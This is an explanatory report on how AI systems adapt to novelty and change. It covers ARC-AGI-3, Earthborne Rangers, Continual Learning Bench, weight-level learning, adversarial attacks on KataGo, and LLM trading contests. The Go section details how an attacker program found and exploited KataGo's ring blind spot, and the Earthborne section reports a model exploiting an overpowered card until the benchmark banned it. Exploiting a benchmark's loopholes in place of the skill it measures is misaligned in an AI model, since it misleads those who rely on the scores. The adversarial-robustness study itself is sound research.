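But Astra solved almost everything, while people solved 42% of the games they tried on the easier public set. At that rate, each game solved by a person costs about $35, including $30 for the attempts and the $5 bonus. Astra is then about ten times as expensive. ARC Prize also estimates the energy a tester's brain uses, which would cost less than a tenth of a cent per game as electricity. This comparison is less useful because OpenAI's prices cover much more than electricity.

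Better memory made the AI system cheaper to run as well as more successful. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra cost $26,098 with the Standard harness and $17,332 with the Provider Adapter. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used about half as many tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) with the Provider Adapter.

### New rules, but not changing ones

ARC Prize does not regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. It notes that the games have a narrow format and that their mechanics and goals are deterministic and closed-ended, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same effect and there is a definite way to win. Few decisions in business or politics have these properties.

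The most important limit of these games as a test of adapting to a changing world is that they test novelty much more than change. Players start knowing almost nothing, but what they learn on the first level generally remains true. Later levels add new elements and combine them with the old ones. Players may have to correct a wrong guess, but they rarely have to give up a rule that used to be right, as they would in the card-sorting test. The games also lack the kind of noise that makes reversal learning difficult. Each person played each game only once, so the human results don't show how much people would have improved with repeated play.

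## Earthborne Rangers and Continual Learning Bench: improving with experience

Most jobs, unlike the ARC-AGI-3 tests, give people many chances to practise. A new employee is slow in the first week and much quicker by the tenth, after learning where things are and which mistakes to avoid. The equivalent in AI is continual learning, which means improving over a series of experiences without forgetting earlier lessons.

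In July 2026, the research organisation Epoch AI reported that leading models played a board game no better after 30 attempts than at the start. By the end of the year, three newer models were improving almost as much as people over ten attempts.

### How the Earthborne Rangers test works

Earthborne Rangers is a card-based board game about exploring a wilderness. According to Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, it suits a test of learning because it is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it in training. It also needs little spatial reasoning, so poor vision is unlikely to explain a low score.

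An AI agent plays the first five days of the game's story ten times. The first eight playthroughs are for learning, and the final score is the better of the last two. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The score is how many of 21 objectives the agent reaches, such as finishing a mission or unlocking a reward. The agent gets the rulebook, a map and a tool for looking up cards, but has to discover the objectives.

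The history of ten playthroughs is too long to fit in a model's input. For most models, compaction shortens it whenever it reaches 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough. The agent can preserve specific details only by writing notes. The game's rules stay the same, so the test measures improvement with practice rather than adaptation to a change.

### No gain from practice in July 2026

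Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 play Earthborne Rangers 30 times. None of them improved, and all stayed far below an experienced human player, who reached about 20 objectives. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat their predecessors from the year before, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, but only because they started at a higher level.

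The models' main tactical mistake was taking too much fatigue, the game's form of damage. Each point of fatigue removes a card from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. A deck has 24 cards, and Epoch AI's figures fit a simple formula in which each round uses up one card plus the fatigue:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + fatigue per round)

An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and so gets 24/1.6 = 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left them 7.7 rounds. Random play, at 3.5 fatigue per round, lasts 5.3 rounds. The models had about half as much time as an expert to reach objectives, and they did not learn from practice how to avoid fatigue.

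The models also explored too little. Players choose a deck before each playthrough, and the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. Even a coarse classification gives 32 types of deck, but each model used one type in at least half of its learning playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried about a quarter as many decks as some older models. Models in the restless bandit task also settled on one option too early.

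Poor notes were only part of the problem. When Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's strategy guide, they reached just 2 to 3.5 more objectives. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more.

### The human baseline and the newest models

Epoch AI tested people between 15 July and 15 August 2026. It recruited 15 participants through the benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and two participants dropped out. Participants earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours. Their pay rose by 25% if they scored 10 or more, which Epoch AI labelled "better than AI", and by 50% if they scored 15 or more, which it labelled "expert performance".

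The participants had almost the same text interface and information as the agents. They also had ten playthroughs, but could stop early if they announced beforehand which two would count. The best participant reached all 21 objectives. The sample was small and unusual, with 13 people from the creators' networks, some of whom already had experience with the game.

| Period | AI scores | AI gain from practice |
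|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Far below an expert's 20 | None, or negative |
| September and October 2026 | Best models above the median participant on average, and occasionally equal to the best | 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting, 2 to 3 for other leading models |
| Newest result, late 2026 | – | Almost as large as people's for the best models |

Scores jumped when GPT-6 Astra was released in September. Epoch AI's page on its researcher Benjamin Ou reports that Astra got a perfect score on more than half of its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card. Epoch AI then banned the card because it let players bypass much of the fatigue and travel management that the game is meant to test. But finding a winning strategy is also a skill, and earlier models had used the card without realising its potential. The best human participant had exploited it too. Because people played before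 the ban, comparing their scores with those of newer models is slightly unfair to the models.

The newest result is from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which reports that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 are the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. A high score alone wouldn't show that a model learned from practice, since it might have played equally well from the start.

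To calculate a model's improvement, Epoch AI runs it again with only two playthroughs and tells it to score as highly as possible immediately. If the model reaches 9 objectives in that run and 12 after the full ten playthroughs, it improved by 3. People can't start again as beginners, so Epoch AI subtracts the better of their first two scores from their final score. Participants knew that their early playthroughs wouldn't count, which may have lowered those scores and exaggerated their improvement, though Epoch AI found no sign that anyone wasted early games.

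The models might learn even more with better memory. Generality Labs, which Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. It suggested making agents reorganise their notes regularly, but Epoch AI refused because it wants to measure whether models do this unprompted. The timing of compaction also matters. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when its history was compacted early than when it was compacted late, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most leading models gained from practice in October.

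### Continual Learning Bench and the gain measure

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests learning from experience on more realistic work. It has six long tasks, each with a hidden structure that an agent can discover and reuse.

| Task | Length | What experience can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing software bugs | 19 bugs in two projects | Where the relevant code and tests are |
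| Monitoring radio signals | 90 scans | Which transmitters exist, including silent ones |
| Estimating patients' survival | 20 datasets from five studies | Which traits affect survival |
| Querying a database | 40 questions | What the cryptic names and formats mean |
| Playing poker | 120 hands | The opponents' fixed habits |
| Forecasting furniture sales | 12 yearly forecasts | How fast sales of each product grow in each city |

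Two of the tasks test adaptation to change especially well. In the database task, the format changes after question 20. One group of products gets a new price column, but the outdated column remains, so an agent that relies on its old notes will get prices wrong. In the poker task, the opponent's style changes four times, twice returning to an earlier one.

A strong model may do well on these tasks without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its memory and once starting afresh on every question. The difference is the gain:

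gain = reward with memory − reward without memory

In the database task, a correct answer scores 1 − q/15, where q is the number of exploratory queries the agent used, and a wrong answer scores 0. Suppose the question is how many verified purchases of electronics there were. An agent that remembers the right table and column needs one query and scores 14/15, or 0.93. If it needs three queries without its memory, it scores 0.80, so the gain from memory is 0.13.

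Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was run with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 40 questions worth a total of 40 points. It scored 22.1 with memory and 8.2 without it, a gain of 13.9 points. To compare gains across tasks, Asawa and colleagues divide each gain by the largest gain possible. Claude Code could have gained 31.8 points (40 − 8.2), so its normalised gain was 13.9/31.8, or 44%.

### Full history against memory systems

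The simplest form of memory keeps the entire history in the model's input. Asawa and colleagues compared this with several systems that select what to keep. In one, the model updates its own notepad. Another, Mem0, extracts facts from past work and retrieves the ten most relevant at each step. A third, ACE, keeps a playbook of lessons and revises it after each question or hand.

| Memory | Model | Average normalised gain | Cost of one run through all six tasks |
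|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $38.60 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% ± 3.4 | $31.50 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18.30 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18.40 |
| ACE | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% ± 3.0 | $14.30 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. It clearly beat the notepad with Sonnet 4.6, but Mem0 matched it with GPT-5.4. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard gives slightly different figures, with a gain of 22.4% for Mem0 and 18.9% for the full history. The results therefore show that dedicated memory systems brought no reliable benefit over the full history, but not that all of them are worse.

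*ContinualSkillBench* found something similar across five domains with 100 related tasks each. Agents that wrote reusable skills into a library did about as well on average as agents that kept their earlier work in the input. The weaker models built larger libraries of narrow skills.

These sequences are short compared with a job. A model can keep most or all of a 40-question task in its input, but not a year of office work, so a long-running agent has to discard or compress some of its history.

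### When memory makes results worse

In the poker task, Sonnet 4.6 won about 317 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands without memory. With its notepad it won only 115, possibly because it applied its notes on one opponent to the next. With the full history it won about 23 more than without memory, a much smaller gain than a player could make by learning the opponents' habits.

Agents also overreacted to their latest results, like a player whose learning rate is too high and who treats noise as a change in the world. One agent decided that it had predicted too many sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. After the next round of feedback, it decided that this forecast was too low and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Its overall score had barely changed between the two rounds, from 0.945 to 0.936.

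Other agents ignored what they had learned. In the survival task, one agent gave the same estimate for 28 of 36 patient groups because the current study hadn't recorded the traits that defined them, even though the agent had seen data on such traits from earlier studies. In the database task, agents often kept early, incorrect beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

People make both kinds of error too, but nobody has published human results on Continual Learning Bench. Snorkel AI, which helped create the benchmark, is working on human baselines for some of the tasks. The newest models on the leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, are older than the models that first improved substantially at Earthborne Rangers, so current systems may do considerably better.

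### Longer tasks and new workplaces

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's AI research team Seed, measures learning within much longer tasks. Agents work for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, such as writing software or reconstructing a gravitational wave from detector data. They can submit their work repeatedly and get feedback. The tasks took human experts an average of 57 hours, but there are no human scores on the same scale.

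An agent's score can rise over time without any learning, because more attempts give it more chances to get lucky. *EdgeBench* tests for this by comparing two ways of giving Claude Opus 4.8 12 hours on 17 tasks. The agent either works continuously, keeping its files and feedback, or starts from scratch every two hours, with only its best result counted. Continuous work scored 43.0 and repeated restarts scored 36.1, so earlier experience helped. But part of the difference may come from keeping unfinished work rather than from learning anything general.

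Average progress over all the tasks follows a curve:

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

S(t) is the best score after t hours, S_max is the score at which progress would eventually stop, t_mid is the time needed to get halfway there, and β sets how steep the curve is. Progress slows as an agent approaches S_max. Opus 4.8's score rose from 39.0 to 45.7 between the second and fourth hours, but only from 48.1 to 51.3 between the sixth and twelfth. Progress on individual tasks was much less regular. In the gravitational-wave task, only 27 of GPT-5.5's 224 submissions brought a meaningful improvement.

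Newer models also learn faster by this measure. On 18 tasks where models started with similar scores, GPT-5.5 (April 2026) gained about eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex (September 2025). *EdgeBench* estimates that learning speed doubles about every three months. However, a model that is simply better at solving problems would also gain more in two hours, so this isn't purely a measure of learning.

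At work, people also have to handle new tasks as they arrive, without being given all the information they need. Fu, Mei and colleagues (2026) simulate this in *The Agent's First Day* with TraineeBench, in which an agent plays a trainee who has to schedule incoming tasks by priority, find missing information and learn general strategies from earlier tasks. They measured success each day over 50 scenarios and compared learning by exploration with learning from human guidance. Leading agents had significant weaknesses, especially in exploring and in learning from experience. The benchmark appeared in January 2026, so this result also predates the models that improved at Earthborne Rangers.

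Even useful additions to a harness can make an agent worse at tasks it could already do. In Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, agents gradually received more tools, written skills and specialist helper agents. Some then failed tasks they had previously solved, although their weights had not changed. In the worst case, performance on earlier tasks fell by 34.7%.

### Why learning in the weights is harder

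Notes and long inputs don't change the model itself, so it has to reread them each time. A system could instead learn by updating its weights during use. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages old skills because both depend on the same weights.

For example, a very small model predicts a kiosk's ice-cream sales by adding a if the day is hot and b if it is a holiday. It has learned a = 10 and b = 10, so it correctly predicts 20 sales on a hot holiday. Then sales on hot working days rise to 16, while sales on hot holidays stay at 20. If the developer trains the model only on the new working days, a rises to 16 and b stays at 10, so the model wrongly predicts 26 sales on a hot holiday.

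The values a = 16 and b = 4 would fit both kinds of day, but training can produce them only if its data also includes the holidays. Developers can likewise reduce forgetting in large models by mixing old data into new training. This is more practical for occasional retraining than for a system that should learn from every working day.

Long training can also make a network worse at learning new things, a problem called loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of picture apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from as much as 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a simple linear model's. The networks kept their ability to learn when the researchers continually reset a small share of their least-used units to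 random values. These networks were far smaller than today's language models, so the result doesn't show how quickly a language model would lose plasticity.

Several groups have tried to make language models learn by updating their weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) taught a model to write its own training material from a passage. After training on this material, the model answered 47.0% of questions about the passage correctly from memory, compared with 33.5% after training on the passage alone. But as it learned from more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

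In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) reduced forgetting by updating only the small parts of the model's memory that respond most to new facts. Performance on an older set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% when they updated all the weights. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used a model that had worked examples in its input to teach a copy of itself that didn't. One model learned several skills in succession this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

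A different approach is to update a model's weights while it reads. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) compresses a long text into some of its weights this way. With 128,000 tokens of text, it ran 2.7 times faster than a model that referred back to the full text. This is more like having a better short-term memory than like gaining years of experience in a job.

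These experiments involved a few skills, sets of facts or documents, and did not compare the models' learning with people's. Asawa and colleagues did not test any system that changes its weights.

### Whether continual learning is a lasting barrier

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case that models' inability to keep learning from experience is a serious barrier in *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025). He compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written instructions. No instructions would be good enough, because much of what a player learns comes from practice and is hard to put into words. Patel argues that people are valuable at work largely because they build up context and learn from their own failures.

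The first results from Earthborne Rangers supported Patel's view. The models didn't improve, even with notes, a rulebook and up to 30 attempts. Newer models later improved through compaction and notes while their weights stayed fixed, which is evidence against a permanent limit. Longer inputs help too. On 42 EdgeBench tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 4.4 points higher after 12 hours with room for a million tokens than with room for 200,000, even though it could save files in both cases.

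Frequent releases can also make up for a model's lack of learning, because a new model can replace the old one before that lack causes serious problems. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting models without built-in reasoning, almost a year separates GPT-4 in March 2023 from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. Five more records had followed by October 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's leading model changed from GPT-5.6 Sol in July to GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

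AI can improve much more between releases than any model does through practice. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the best models had trouble winning at Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, but that the best models six months later won more than nine in ten games at its basic difficulty. A person might have improved as much by playing for six months, but the AI improvement came from replacing the models.

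Replacing a model with a newer one works best for general skills and widely available knowledge. The harness still has to supply the new model with local details, such as that a particular customer always pays late or that the accounts department changed its forms last week. The new model can use its predecessor's notes, but they may be incomplete or wrong. Employers face the same problem when they replace someone who leaves, but an experienced employee who stays can keep using what they have learned without writing it down.

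## Go: an amateur's wins against a superhuman program

Unlike the AI systems in the previous tests, KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go much better than any person, faced an opponent that was searching for its weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program to beat it. This attacker won 97% of its games with a strategy that a human novice can beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, then learned the strategy and, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot.

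### How KataGo learned to play

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones never move once placed. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and removes the whole group from the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

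KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning. Before each move, the program searches possible continuations. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked, from June 2022, was stronger than any person when it searched more than 128 positions per move. It had learned from about 57 million games against itself.

### The program trained to beat it

The attacker trained against a copy of KataGo with fixed weights. It could query the copy for its response to any position, but had no access to the weights. A program that trains against itself plans as if its opponent will play the way it does. The attacker instead planned using KataGo's actual responses, so it could learn moves that worked only against KataGo.

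The attacker first won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and a technicality in the scoring rules put the attacker ahead at that point. The attacker won 99.9% of games this way against KataGo playing without search. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing too early, the attacker lost every game.

When the researchers repeated the training, the new attacker found a more serious flaw. It won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. It still won 36 of 50 games when KataGo searched 10 million, which takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

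The attacker is poor at Go in general. A novice on the team beat it, and it had a beginner's rating after more than 2,300 games against the public on the Go server KGS. Yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so as in rock-paper-scissors, no player beats everyone.

### How the trap works

The attacker first places a few stones that look doomed. KataGo surrounds them with a connected ring of stones, which the attacker then slowly surrounds from outside. When the ring has no liberties left, the attacker captures all of it, often turning a hopeless position into a win.

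In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before the tenth move. The attacker placed its bait around move 20 and began to surround the ring at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before it.

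Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) say in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an amateur can defend against the trap almost every time. The simplest defence is to capture the stones inside the ring before losing the ring.

KataGo's creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once. Information about a group passes through the network from stone to stone. In a ring, it returns to where it started, and the network may not detect the repetition. If the network counted a ring's three liberties twice, it would evaluate the ring as if it had six, making it seem much safer than it is.

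Wu's explanation is unproven, but the ring shape clearly matters. Tseng and colleagues built a small-board position that Black should win, but their own Go program gave White a 79.9% chance. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, White's chance fell to 1.7%.

### Why self-play left the flaw

Rings are rare in normal play, so few appeared in KataGo's training games. KataGo also had little chance to learn from those that did, because it trained by playing against itself. If it wrongly evaluated a ring as safe, it made the same error when playing the other side and did not try to capture the ring. The mistake then had no effect on the game, so training did not correct it.

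The rules of Go and the right move in each position stayed the same. The attacker deliberately changed only which positions came up, so this was covariate shift rather than concept drift.

Self-play has left other flaws in Go programs. They are bad at judging ladders, which are chases across the board that beginners learn early, and at an opening called the Flying Dagger, which requires some unusual moves. Wu solved both problems in KataGo by hand, writing a separate program to read ladders and adding many variations of the opening to the training. He could make these repairs only because people already knew about the flaws.

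### Kellin Pelrine's games

The *Financial Times* described Pelrine as one level below the top amateur ranking. The paper's figure of 14 wins in 15 games matches news reports from the time, such as Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*. Pelrine played JBXKata005, a KataGo bot run by someone outside the team. It was then the strongest bot on KGS.

Fifteen games are enough to rule out luck, because the 95% interval for Pelrine's win rate runs from 68% to almost 100%, while even top professionals almost never beat such programs in normal play. Pelrine also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would beat practically anyone. In other games, Pelrine beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, while each searched 100,000 positions per move.

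It is less clear how quickly Pelrine adapted, because Wang and colleagues do not say how long the strategy took to learn. Mezha.Media quotes him as saying it was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult". Pelrine was also the research team's Go expert and had studied the attacker's games, so his wins don't show what an ordinary player would have managed without that preparation. But other people have also used the strategy to beat several leading Go programs.

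### Three attempts at repair

In December 2022, Wu began using positions with a ring as the starting point for a small share of KataGo's training games, 0.08% at first. By May 2023, the original attacker could no longer win when KataGo used a reasonable amount of search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new version, and the attacker won 47% of games with a slightly different ring.

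Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, a defender and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. The other was a new program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board more directly than KataGo's network can. The researchers trained new attackers against each program.

| Program | New attacker's win rate, 4,096 positions per move | New attacker's win rate, 65,536 positions per move |
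|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

The attackers had different amounts of training, so the rise from 47% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse. Wang and colleagues stopped training their attacker when a conference deadline arrived, and the later attackers built on it.

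All the attackers in the table used rings. Another attacker found a new flaw. In what Tseng and colleagues call the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stops KataGo from recapturing. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but far fewer when it searched more than about 1,000.

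The vision transformer's result is evidence that KataGo's type of network does not cause the flaw. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause, but they did not test a program trained any other way.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports a more encouraging result. A network that combines both types cut a ring attacker's success rate from 70% to 24%. However, the paper leaves other attack strategies to future research, and the earlier repairs also seemed to work until somebody trained a new attacker.

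More search is not a complete solution either. Wang and colleagues took ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move, and found that searching 500,000 positions corrected the move in eight of them. But in five harder positions, KataGo still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

### Whether retraining solves the problem

A defender of AI systems could reply that developers can retrain a program's weights whenever somebody finds a flaw. Each repair worked against the attack it was designed for. Defending also took less computing power than attacking. In the nine-round contest, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defenders.

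But each repair was too narrow. When the defender that had survived nine rounds searched 512 positions per move, it lost 81% of games to a new attacker trained with 5% of the computing power used to train the defender. The attacker had not trained on the earlier rounds but still found its own version of the ring attack. It won 4% of games when the defender searched 4,096 positions per move, so the training had made the program harder to beat but still vulnerable.

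Human players generalise much better than KataGo across ring attacks. The rings differed in size, location and the stones inside them, but Tseng and colleagues found that these differences hardly matter to a person. Someone who knows how to beat one ring attack could almost certainly beat them all, whereas KataGo had to learn each variation separately. This is stronger evidence of a human advantage than Pelrine's 14 wins, because it compares how much each side learned from a few examples.

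Pelrine also beat repaired versions of KataGo, again by studying the attackers' games. Using one ring attack, he beat the December 2023 version on his third attempt, with KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move. Another ring attack took him more than 20 attempts, with KataGo searching 512 positions per move. He could copy the gift attack only when KataGo did no search. The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024, so they don't show how vulnerable today's version is.

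### What people and machines each contributed

The flaw was found by Wang and colleagues' program, rather than by a person, after about a million games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it to practise and analyse games, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the ring before. People then learned the strategy from examples, used it against other programs and recognised its variations.

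The comparison is also uneven, because nobody has searched for human weaknesses in the same way. A person cannot play a million games against an attacker without remembering any of them. People may have blind spots that such a search would reveal, although they would probably notice them after a few similar losses.

KataGo normally can't notice this because it keeps no memory of earlier games, so it can lose to the same trap hundreds of times. An AI agent that keeps notes, like those that learned to play Earthborne Rangers, could at least record what had beaten it. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update a program while an opponent is looking for flaws, but did not test any. The Go experiments therefore show that a program with fixed weights and no memory is easy to exploit, but they did not test how well an AI system that learns between games would do.

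### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo in 2026

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul with a two-stone head start. A report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values this head start at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turns.

After a heavy defeat in the first game, Shin changed strategy and opened the second with the Flying Dagger. Its long sequence of moves fills much of the board early, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won by 4.5 points and became the first player to beat KataGo in an official game, according to *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* (천, 2026). Shin won the deciding game by 11.5 points, according to *AI 넘은 申의 한 수… ‘인간지능’ 희망을 봤다* (권, 2026).

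Shin's change of plan looks like adaptation, but three games are too few to establish that it led to the two wins. If each side had a 50% chance in every game, Shin would have a one-in-eight chance of losing the first and winning the next two. KataGo also remained the stronger player. It made up about 12 points of Shin's 17-point head start in the second game and about 5 in the third. These figures are rough, since Shin was protecting a lead and would have played differently without one.

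## Live markets: trading against opponents who adapt

The Go attacker was one program searching for flaws in another. In a financial or betting market, thousands of traders look for one another's mistakes and switch methods when their old ones stop making money. This makes markets the hardest of the changing environments considered so far.

Most language models that traded or bet on their own in 2025 and 2026 lost money. Most human day traders lose money too, and most professional funds do worse than a stock market index, so these losses don't show that people adapt better. Two AI forecasting firms say they have made large profits, but there is little evidence for these claims.

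### Why an accurate forecast can lose money

Suppose a prediction-market contract pays $1 if a merger goes through. A bot estimates the chance at 60% and buys the contract for 55 cents. If the estimate is right, the contract pays 60 cents on average, so the bot's expected gain is 5 cents.

But somebody chose to sell at that price. Suppose a quarter of the bot's trades are with sellers who know more than it does, and the true chance in those trades is only 40%. The bot then loses 15 cents on average in each of them, and its overall expected gain is

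0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × (−15) = 0 cents

before fees, and negative after them. Economists call this adverse selection. The bot's estimates may be good across all the contracts it considers, but informed traders sell to it mostly when it is paying too much. A forecasting tournament has no such effect, because nobody gets to choose which of a rival's forecasts to bet against.

Patterns also become less profitable as traders exploit them. If a contract that pays $1 is priced at 55 cents but has a 60% chance of paying out, traders who notice will buy it and push the price up. At 59 cents the expected gain is 1 cent, which a fee may wipe out. This is concept drift that the traders themselves cause. A strategy that performs very well when tested on old prices can therefore earn nothing today.

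The size of a bet matters as well. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, describe the standard rule, the Kelly criterion, which maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money. For a contract that pays $1, the share of money to stake is

f = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the probability of winning and c is the price. In the merger example, f is 0.05/0.45, or 11%. The table shows what happens to $100 after 100 such bets, if the bettor wins 60 of them as expected or only 55.

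| Stake on each bet | 60 wins | 55 wins |
|---|---|---|
| 11% of the money (full Kelly) | $166 | $60 |
| 5.6% of the money (half Kelly) | $146 | $88 |

With 55 wins, the price was exactly right, so every bet was fair. The bettor still lost 40% by staking too much, because 55 gains of 9% did not make up for the losses of 11%. Halving the stake gives up some of the profit but removes most of the loss.

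### Live tests in 2026

During the 2026 football World Cup, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok each searched the web, forecast all 104 matches and placed virtual bets of $100. None had a better Brier score than the betting odds. Their returns ranged from −18% to +10%, and betting the same amount on the favourite in every match would have earned more than any of them did. All four lost money when they bet against the market.

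The models agreed on the most likely result in 92% of matches, so the wide range of returns came largely from how they bet. The passive bettor was probably lucky, since bookmakers set their odds to profit from such customers. A single tournament is too short to rank bettors reliably.

The University of Hong Kong (HKU) ran a six-week live trading test in 2026. According to HKU, Kimi K2.5 earned the highest return, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and DeepSeek V3.2 used a lot of leverage and had larger falls in value. Leverage means taking a position larger than the trader's own money, which multiplies gains and losses. GPT-5.4 put little money at risk, so it neither gained nor lost much. Trading more often did not reliably improve results.

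Jack Jiang, who directed HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, concludes that gaps between models widen when they have to adapt in real time. But leverage alone can produce wide gaps. If two models buy the same asset and it falls by 5%, the one without leverage loses 5% and the one with threefold leverage loses 15%, although neither adapted better. The ranking also may not last, because Kimi K2.5 had the worst results of the five models in KellyBench.

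Other researchers have built tests that can run for longer. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) covers American shares and the prediction market Polymarket. *StockBench* (2025) gives models daily prices, company fundamentals and news headlines over several months. The test in *When Agents Trade* (2025) runs continuously and combines each harness with several models, which helps separate the model's contribution from the harness's.

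Models often lose money in these contests. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reports that the research blog Flat Circle followed 11 contests and found that at least one model made a profit in each, but the median model did so in only two. The median is more informative than the top result, which may have been luck.

### Alpha Arena

The best-known contest, Alpha Arena, used real money. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, by its organiser, the American research lab Nof1, examines whether a language model can trade systematically with minimal guidance. In the first season, from 18 October to early November 2025, six models each received $10,000 to trade contracts on cryptocurrency prices, with up to 20 times leverage. At the maximum leverage, a 5% price move in the wrong direction wipes out the whole stake.

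| Model | Return over 17 days |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −30.8% |
| Grok 4 | −45.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −56.7% |
| GPT-5 | −62.7% |

These figures come from Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* gives the same results for the two winners but different ones for the rest, including losses of 42% for Claude and 58% for Grok. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* reports a 63% loss for GPT-5. All three report that four of the six models lost money.

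Most of the accounts went from profit to loss when the market reversed around 22 October. The models may have adapted too slowly, but one reversal in a highly leveraged market is weak evidence of that. They also received no news, only prices and lists of current buy and sell offers, so they could not look up why the market was moving. Nof1 published no comparison with holding bitcoin, but a trader who kept the $10,000 in cash would have come third.

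The next round, from 20 November to early December 2025, used tokens that follow the prices of American technology shares. Eight models each traded under four sets of rules, with $10,000 in each account, or $320,000 in total. One set of rules enforced strict limits on losses, and another showed the models their rivals' rankings. Only six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and all 32 together lost about a third of the money. Grok 4.20 did best, gaining 34.6% when it could see the rankings and 12.1% over its four accounts.

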